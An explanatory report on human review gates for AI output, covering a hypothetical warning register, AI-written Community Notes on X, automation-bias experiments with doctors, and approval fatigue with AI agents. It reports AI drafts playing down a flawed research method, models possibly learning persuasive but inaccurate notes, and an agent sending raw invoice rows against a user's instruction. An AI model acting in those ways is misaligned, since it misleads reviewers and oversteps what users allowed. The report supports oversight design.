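A crash can also make the register publish twice. Suppose publishing a warning includes emailing 50,000 subscribers. The program sends the email and crashes before it marks the warning as published. When it restarts, it finds the approved warning still unmarked and sends the email again. If the program marked the warning first, a crash between the two steps would leave the warning marked as published even though nobody had received it.

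Jarmak's remedy is to save the intended operation with an identifier before attempting it, and to use the same identifier for every retry. An email service that has already handled that identifier can then return the earlier result instead of sending the email again. If the outside service cannot recognise repeats, a person must find out what happened before anyone retries. Used identifiers must be kept for as long as a retry is possible, because deleting one makes a duplicate possible again. When two reviewers open the same draft, the database can avoid a similar problem by accepting only the first decision.

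### AI-written Community Notes on X

The social network X, formerly Twitter, requires this kind of approval on a large scale. Volunteers write Community Notes, short corrections to misleading posts, and X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but only people can rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025) had argued for this division in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, reasoning that people trust the notes because of who evaluates them, not who drafts them.

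Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is the individual rater's tendency. fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which in practice correspond closely to left and right in politics. The note's own score, iₙ, is what remains after accounting for these terms, and it has to reach about 0.40 for the note to appear.

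Suppose μ is 0.2, the raters have no individual tendencies, and their viewpoints are −1 for the left and +1 for the right. If every rater gives a note 1, the formula fits with fₙ = 0 and iₙ = 0.8, and the note appears. If everyone on the left gives it 1 and everyone on the right gives it 0, the formula fits with fₙ = −0.5 and iₙ = 0.3, and the note stays hidden. The result is the same if 90 of 100 raters are on the left, so a note that 90% of raters like can still fail. The real calculation also pulls iₙ towards zero, and several ratings are needed to overcome this. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note effectively needs about ten ratings to appear.

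The programme also limits what reaches the raters. A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes, at least 95% of which need working links. After that, its daily allowance depends on its hit rate (notes rated helpful minus notes rated unhelpful, divided by the total). A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. If eight of a writer's last ten decided notes were unhelpful, the allowance falls to two a day. X also rejects a second note from the same account on the same post, but an operator with several accounts can submit two.

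X's own AI system, the Community Writer, has to use the same public interface as other people's AI systems. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared, but received only 22% of the ratings. These figures come from Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme, but outsiders can check such claims because X publishes the notes and ratings.

Outside studies compared AI and human writers and got opposite results:

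| | AI notes that appeared | Human notes that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| One AI writer and people on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The upper row is from *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of 31,464 AI notes by the R Street Institute, a think tank. It compares AI and human notes on different posts. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, including those hardly anyone sees. The lower row is from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), in which the researchers ran their own AI writer. Its notes usually arrived after the human ones and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored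 slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. This is the fairest of the three comparisons, and it suggests that raters like AI notes at least as much as human ones.

A note can please raters and still be wrong. Li and colleagues warned that models trained to earn good ratings might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, and X does train its AI writer on what people have found helpful. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that was before AI could write notes. Raters do catch AI notes on posts that don't need one, the reason given in about half of their "not helpful" ratings. For instance, one AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was only a joke.

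X also leaves a note unpublished when too few people rate it, which holds back many notes that raters would probably have approved. In the R Street Institute data, 71.5% of AI notes were still undecided. Some had divided the raters along political lines, but 7,040 had received too few ratings. The institute estimated that 6,193 of these would have appeared if more people had rated them, because 88.8% of the AI notes that got a verdict were approved. That estimate is probably too high, since volunteers can ignore a note they find unhelpful, so the notes that attract ratings are likely to be the better ones.

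Approval of a note on X can be reversed. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account it corrected then urged more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote it down, and after about a day the note lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change, but the people running a register that let the public vote on its warnings would have to expect manufacturers to try the same thing.

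### Where the gate belongs

A Community Note is short enough for raters to judge when it is finished, but in longer work an early mistake may be hard to see by the end. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) required a person's approval at three points in a workflow where AI agents carried out social-science studies. The person had to approve the research question before seeing any results, then the method for separating cause from coincidence before seeing the final estimates, and finally the paper itself. The order matters because researchers who have already seen an exciting result find it easier to excuse the method that produced it.

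The main experiment consisted of 200 complete runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four datasets. Half were controlled runs, which had the gates and used fixed programs to handle the data and statistics. In the other half, the model wrote its own code and nobody intervened. Three experts, who did not know which runs were controlled, looked for critical failures such as invented references or questions that the data could not answer. They found such failures in 72% of the uncontrolled runs and 16% of the controlled ones. The gap was widest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, at 88% against 16%, perhaps because the model had seen little like them in training.

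Those figures combine the effects of the gates and the fixed programs. Another 80 runs, on two of the datasets, separated them:

| Share of runs that failed | With gates | Without gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs for data and statistics | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Gates alone lowered the failure rate from 70% to 45%, and fixed programs alone lowered it to 35%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the size of the gates' effect and the ranking are both uncertain. For example, the difference between 35% and 20% is seven failures versus four, which could easily be due to chance.

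The way failures were counted also favours the gates, because a run did not count as a failure if the person at the last gate refused the flawed paper. That makes sense in a study of what gets published, but a gate that refused everything would have a perfect record. In the main experiment, 35% of the controlled runs lacked a credible method for establishing cause, yet only 16% counted as failures. This suggests that people stopped at least 19 of the 100 runs instead of improving them. One stopped paper claimed to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. A standard check showed that the rural and urban groups were already diverging before the scheme began, and early AI drafts played this down.

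Zhu and colleagues also give a formula for the share of a supervisor's effort that should go to the gate at one stage, with the rest going to general oversight:

share = (1 / a) × ln(χ × n × a / z)

In the formula, n is the number of candidate outputs the AI generates, χ is larger when the candidates are more alike in quality, and a and z are the productivity of effort at the gate and in general oversight. If a is 2 and both χ and z are 1.5, the gate should get 35% of the effort when there is one candidate and 90% when there are three. If χ × n × a is no larger than z, there should be no gate. The researchers chose the formula's assumptions partly for simplicity, and their experiment did not test it directly, so it is more useful as a reminder that some stages need no gate than as a way to set staffing.

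The study is a reason to consider adding a gate to the register before the model drafts a warning. A reviewer who first sees the charger case as a finished warning has to work backwards to check whether its four reports concern the same charger. It would be easier to settle that, and how much evidence a warning needs, before the model has written a persuasive paragraph and before the reviewer knows which company made the product. Jarmak's rule is to put checkpoints where a person can still change the outcome with reasonable effort. Each additional gate takes reviewers' time, though, and one is enough for a simple recall notice.

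### How a gate fails

Jarmak built an approval queue for decisions that an agent was not permitted to make, and later audited it. Some scripts continued without approval when a required component was missing, and commands could run without the validation that the queue should have enforced. In another of Jarmak's systems, a check that should have required a reproducible bug before any code change stopped working because one program was missing from the computer. Two cases from one engineer cannot show how common such faults are, but the faults are easy to create. A programmer writes "if the checker finds a problem, stop" and forgets to handle the case where the checker doesn't run.

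Output can also bypass a working approval gate. The register might have an old script that still has the website's password, or a search page that shows drafts from the holding area as well as published warnings. Staff can find such routes by listing every account that can write to the website and every program that can read the drafts.

An unpublished draft can still do harm. If the drafting system searches the register's own files, it may cite the draft later as an earlier warning, and a statistics page may count the draft as an incident. The word "draft" can easily be lost in copying, as the scores were in the colleague's spreadsheet. In software projects, labels that mark AI-written code can also be lost when programmers combine or copy changes. The simplest protection is to let other systems read only published warnings. A system that needs to learn from unpublished material should keep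 each text together with its status. The Community Writer does this when it compares a new note with the 100 latest notes that raters found helpful and, separately, with the 100 latest that they rejected or that it deleted because of their ratings.

Finally, the reviewer's decision may not control what is published. The reviewer may reject a warning that is already on the website, or approve a summary while the program publishes a longer text. Jarmak judges gates by four conditions from a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must be able to stop or change the action, get the relevant evidence in time, decide without a forced default or an impossible deadline, and intend to do the job. The first condition is the easiest to test. Staff try to make the gate fail in a copy of the system that cannot reach the public. They switch off each component in turn, change a text after its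 approval and try to reuse an old approval. Then they submit an invented warning about a kettle, reject it, and look for it on the website, in the subscribers' email and in the next day's drafts.

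## How often reviewers catch wrong outputs, and what helps

A gate that passes all these tests still publishes whatever the reviewer approves, so the quality of the warnings depends on how many wrong drafts the reviewer notices. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that human review works only if reviewers are effective and consistent, and that sometimes they are not. In studies of medical staff, reviewers caught from about 20% to about 90% of errors.

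### From the catch rate to the published errors

Of the register's 84 drafts a day, 48 are wrong and 36 are right. Suppose the reviewer catches 75% of the wrong ones and also rejects three good ones by mistake. Twelve wrong drafts then get through along with 33 good ones, so 12 of the 45 published warnings are wrong, or 27%. In general,

share of published warnings that are wrong = W × (1 − c) / (W × (1 − c) + R − L)

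where W is the number of wrong drafts, R the number of right ones, c the catch rate and L the number of good drafts that the reviewer loses.

| Catch rate | Wrong warnings published | All warnings published | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 48 | 84 | 57% |
| 25% | 36 | 69 | 52% |
| 75% | 12 | 45 | 27% |

At a catch rate of 25%, the reviewer stops 12 wrong warnings a day, but slightly more than half of the published warnings are still wrong. To bring that share below 5%, the reviewer would have to catch at least 47 of the 48 wrong drafts.

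A better drafting system would also help. If it produced 24 wrong drafts instead of 48, and the reviewer still caught 75% of them, 6 of 39 published warnings would be wrong. Raising the catch rate to 87.5% with the current system would have the same effect. But with a better drafting system, the reviewer would see fewer errors and may stop looking for them.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Reviewers miss some errors because they don't know enough to recognise them, but they also miss errors when the evidence is in front of them. Psychologists have two main explanations for this, automation bias and anchoring. In automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, people use the automated answer instead of gathering and weighing the evidence themselves. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point, so someone who sees an answer first tends to look for evidence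 that fits it and give other evidence less weight. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons why doctors may adopt an AI recommendation instead of questioning it.

At the register, a reviewer with automation bias approves the charger warning without opening the customer's report. An anchored reviewer opens the report, finds "smelled of burning", which fits the draft, and overlooks the lamp. Both approvals look the same in the log, but the two errors need different remedies. Showing the report beside the draft might be enough for the first reviewer. The anchored reviewer has already seen the report and might do better by reading it before the draft.

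### Experiments with wrong advice

The best-known demonstration is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to give the system credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

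| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, which shows how far advice can mislead experts. But a hospital cannot use this result to estimate how often its own radiologists would be misled. Three in ten suggestions in the study were wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

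Training made a much bigger difference in a newer experiment. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented case descriptions. Each came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either sound or deliberately wrong by at least 33 percentage points. When the estimate was wrong, residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases, down from 77.3%. The rate hardly changed for residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation (89.3%, down from 90.7%).

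Surprisingly, these trainees resisted wrong advice better than the experts in the 2023 experiment. The format may explain the difference. The residents read written findings, and anyone who knew what those findings implied could see that a low risk estimate did not fit. The radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, which leaves more room for doubt and therefore for a suggestion to influence their judgment.

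A missing flag can mislead people too. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez cites, ten British breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI marks. Among the cases the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% of the cancers without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But if the effect carries over to the register, staff who look through the 916 unflagged reports will find fewer of the four serious ones than if no reports had been flagged.

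#### Drafts that doctors had to approve

The register's reviewer approves text, a task Biro and colleagues tested in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors in a simulation edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before sending them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccines, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

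The PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that doctors missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. If the register's reviewers caught one third of faulty drafts, 32 of its 65 published warnings would be wrong.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. An entry marked "edited" in the register's log is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer found the error. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, so most of them had not sensed a problem.

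In both the blood clot and the diabetic emergency cases, the draft left out something vital. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-written clinical notes, explains that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. Omissions were also more common than inventions in the notes. Reported rates suggest that models invented material in 1.47% of the sentences they wrote and left out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript.

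Evidence from real clinics is somewhat more reassuring. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in live pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing before they were sent. Doctors in these pilots were protected by being able to ignore a poor draft, which a simulation may not allow. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. Their notes were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without the chatbot, so they had evidently not copied its assessments wholesale. Neither finding gives a catch rate, because nobody planted errors and counted how many the doctors missed.

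#### Whether training protects doctors, and whether this is automation bias at all

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average and the others scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors didn't lower scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases where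 they appeared by about 28 points.

So a course did not fully protect these doctors from AI errors. Whether it helped is unknown because the trial included no untrained doctors, as Sánchez notes. The trial also had no group without AI. The 14-point difference reflects both the three harmful recommendations that the faulty group received and the three helpful ones that only the other group received.

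The scores may also have fallen simply because the information was wrong, as they would have with a false laboratory result. Sánchez cites some evidence for this reading, an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. A trial would need such a comparison to show a bias towards machines in particular, and Qazi and colleagues did not make one.

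The name doesn't change how many wrong warnings the register publishes, but it does affect the choice of remedy. If people defer to plausible advice from any source, telling reviewers to distrust machines will achieve little. A second reviewer may also find it hard to question a draft that they know a respected colleague has approved.

### An AI system that stopped working during the experiment

A system that has worked well for months can also break down. Schlicker and colleagues simulated a malfunction that gets worse over time. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in testing.

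The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, and none in the last block. In that block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the one in the headphones, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to classify the sound first, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this requirement *cognitive forcing*, and the researchers expected it to help people override bad advice.

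Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so reviewers caught 58% of the wrong recommendations. That is a poor result, since half of the sounds were abnormal and guessing at random would have caught about 50%.

Judging first brought no benefit. In the last block, participants who had judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The groups were small and the scores varied widely, so this is weak evidence that judging first does harm. A standard calculation gives a range of about −2 to 27 points for the true gap.

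In the judge-first group, the accuracy of participants' first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so they could still do the task, even with mismatched pictures. In the last block, every switch to the AI's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and enough participants switched to pull the final score below the unassisted one. Participants' confidence also fell, even though their first answers were no worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

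After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

More than a third of the participants were students, and they worked without a patient to examine or any other test results. The system also failed much faster than most real ones would, and always in the same order. Perhaps most importantly, the procedure never showed participants the correct answer, so they could detect the decline only from their own disagreements with the AI. A register's reviewer is often in the same position. If the classifier breaks, the reviewer sees a run of strange drafts and may well blame the customers. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to watch for malfunctions with monitoring tools, instead of leaving this to the treating doctor.

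### Where review removed most of the errors

O'Kane and colleagues report a much more encouraging result. Human review of notes that doctors had dictated to speech recognition software reduced the share with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The original study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), followed 217 notes from two American healthcare organisations. Professional transcriptionists corrected the software's text, and then the doctor who had dictated the note checked and signed it.

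| Version of the note | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| From the software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists cut significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then cut the remainder by about half. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who received only the errors that a professional had already missed. But some doctors clearly did not read carefully. When transcriptionists cannot make out a word, they leave a row of question marks for the doctor to fill in, and 16 signed notes still contained these marks.

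Unlike the doctors in Biro's simulation, the transcriptionists were professional checkers and could compare the text with a recording of what the doctor had said. Many of the software's errors were also easy to see, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial high resolution anoscopy". Language models seldom make mistakes of that kind. A draft that blames a faulty battery can read well even if the customer never mentioned a battery, and a reviewer can only discover this by checking the customer's report.

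Doctors working alone can catch errors fairly well when the check is familiar. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, which implies that they caught about 75% of the errors in ordinary practice. The errors they missed led to unnecessary drug treatment in 10% of all cases.

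Careful review also takes time. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. The register's reviewer has almost six minutes for each draft, so an edit of that length would leave very little time for a phone call.

### Judging before seeing the draft

The register could have its reviewer read the customer's report and decide whether it deserves a public warning before seeing the draft. The heart-sound experiment is a reason not to expect much from this alone. *AI and XAI second opinion* describes a further risk, *false confirmation*, in which the reviewer makes a mistake and the AI output happens to agree with it, so the reviewer has no reason to look again.

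Once the AI had become unreliable in the heart-sound experiment, participants' first answers were better than their final ones. A register could therefore record the reviewer's first answer and send every disagreement with the draft to a colleague, so that the reviewer cannot defer to the AI unnoticed. Schlicker and colleagues did not test such a rule, and it would add a second reading for some drafts, but it is aimed at the revisions that made their participants' answers worse.

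Judging first may also help people keep their skills. Sánchez cites a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months might explain the drop. If reliance on AI caused it, a reviewer who only reads finished drafts may gradually lose the ability to assess a raw report.

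### Nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose as before. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) reused their earlier trial's design with 72 AI-trained doctors and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained serious errors, but this time both groups received them. Half of the doctors also saw two cues. One showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. The other showed an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, as a number and a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

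Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. That is a real gain from an easy change, although it could be large or barely noticeable given the width of the interval. The trial cannot show how much each of the two cues contributed. The general accuracy figure seems the less likely cause, because a similar figure did not protect participants in the heart-sound experiment and may have misled them.

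The traffic light gives the doctor the combined opinion of three other models as well as a nudge, so scores could rise even if the doctors were no more vigilant than before. It also depends on those models making different mistakes. The researchers had planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than the mistakes that language models tend to share. If all three models make the same mistake as the one that wrote the draft, the reviewer sees a green light beside a wrong warning. The register should check its lights against past drafts before showing them to anyone, as it does with scores.

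### Explanations and attached evidence

Explaining an AI system's answers may not help reviewers catch more errors, though many designers expect it to. In a study of deliberately biased diagnostic AI, clinicians who saw only the AI's predictions were right 61.7% of the time, and those who also saw explanations were right 63.9% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*). *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected how well people and AI performed together.

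Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same experiments to see whether participants learned the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave this feedback. Berger and colleagues compared each combination of person and AI with whichever did better alone, and measured the difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g). The combination did worse when participants received explanations but no feedback (g = −0.31). It tended to do better when they received both explanations and feedback (g = 0.30), although the range of −0.18 to 0.48 includes no effect.

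This makes sense, because people can learn from explanations when to trust a system only if they later find out when it was wrong. But no study had varied the feedback within one experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The register can try giving feedback with little effort by telling reviewers what the laboratory found about each charger. Drafts with planted errors would give them feedback sooner.

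Unlike an explanation, attached evidence lets the reviewer check a claim without relying on the model's account of its own reasoning. Sánchez suggests that AI helps radiologists find cancers partly because they can inspect a marked spot with little effort, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. This is a hypothesis, and the most relevant experiment supports only part of it. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors were most accurate when AI advice came with marks on the image, but all of the advice was correct. The marks may have helped doctors accept good advice without making them better at rejecting bad advice.

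For the register, attaching evidence would mean showing the customer's own words beside each claim. Next to "scorched a duvet", the reviewer would read "I think it may have scorched the duvet" and see at once that the draft left out the customer's doubt. The reviewer would still miss the lamp, because no claim in the draft mentions it, so the page should also highlight every sentence of the customer's report that the draft does not use. Ordinary software should copy the quotations, since a language model might alter them.

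The transcriptionists' results are the best argument for this approach, because the transcriptionists could also compare the text with its source. Those results do not prove that the approach would work for fluent drafts. But a reviewer needs the customer's report to judge the warning anyway, so there is little downside to putting the relevant sentence from the report where the reviewer will see it.

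### Whether a reviewer can make a better AI worse

The main finding by Vaccaro and colleagues is that whether a reviewer improves the result, as all these remedies assume, depends on who is better at the task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

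Two tasks from one of the studies show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI gets it wrong. People who could barely spot fake reviews on their own had no sound basis for overruling a system that was better at it.

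Doctors using AI can also score lower than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. The median score was 74% for doctors using conventional resources and 76% for those who could also use GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The gap was smaller in the first block of the heart-sound experiment, where participants scored 81% and the AI scored 90%. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a more recent trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks.

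Some of this loss comes from the opposite of automation bias, when people reject correct advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, a study of doctors reading 50 head scans, concludes that relying on AI too little did more harm than relying on it too much. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, studies often find that people are averse to advice from algorithms, and that experts are the most averse. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, summarised by Medical Economics, concludes that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two together.

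That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. The loss is an average over experiments in which most participants got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Using detailed data from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that participants did learn to follow a better AI when the experiment gave them useful signals. But as models improve, AI will outperform people on more tasks, and an organisation cannot assume that its reviewers are adding accuracy.

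The register can work out when its own reviewer would start to do harm. The reviewer catches 75% of wrong drafts and rejects 3 of 36 good ones, or one in 12. At present this prevents 36 errors a day and causes three. Suppose a much better system produced only four wrong drafts among the 84. The same reviewer would stop three of them and reject about seven good warnings. The two effects balance when

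W × 0.75 = (84 − W) / 12

which gives W = 8.4, or 10% of the drafts. Below that error rate, the reviewer makes more mistakes than they correct. If losing a good warning does twice as much harm as publishing a wrong one, the balance shifts to about 18%.

This calculation treats every rejection as final, but a colleague could check them. With the better system, the reviewer would reject only about ten drafts a day, and the colleague could reread them all in an hour. About seven of those ten products would be dangerous, so the colleague should phone the customer before the register drops a warning.

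## Approving the actions of AI agents

The register's reviewer approves finished drafts, but an AI agent may also open files, run commands, change a database or send messages before it produces a result. Many agents ask permission before each step that could change something. Suppose the register replaced its drafting system with an agent that looks up each product, searches for earlier incidents and emails the customer before it writes a warning. If each of the day's 84 cases took 40 actions and the reviewer had to approve every one, there would be 3,360 requests a day. At 16 seconds each, they would take about 15 hours to answer.

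*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people spent a median of 16 seconds on an ordinary approval prompt and approved more than half of the unsafe actions.

### Why one action is hard to judge

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, some steps later, asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows, which the user ruled out at the start.

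Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
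| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last display added no facts, only a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and its advantage over the log is uncertain. The adjusted difference was about 8 points in its favour, with a range from 20 points in its favour to 4 against. When the problem depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

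Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, the register's 3,360 requests would take 31 hours instead of 15, making it even less practical to approve every action.

Most real approval prompts resemble the top row of the table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that the most informative displays accompany file edits and whole plans, while the most common prompt shows a command on a single line. A programmer might see "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to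 avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

### Approval fatigue

When requests come too often, people develop *approval fatigue* and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Its effect resembles that of automation bias, but it can occur even when the reviewer does not particularly trust the system and simply wants the next prompt to go away.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were reporting their own habits. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, with three hours left to deliver some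 work, expected to read nothing, test the result and ship it.

In the same survey, three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible as long as dangerous requests look dangerous, but the request for report.csv did not.

Many users eventually turn off approval prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports from the same research that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them have evidently moved from approving steps to watching the work and stepping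 in. This puts them on the loop, where they are protected only if they notice a mistake in time.

### Anthropic's comparison of people with an automated check

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. In this mode a classifier, rather than the user, examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons and contains the most detailed comparison so far of manual approval with an automated substitute.

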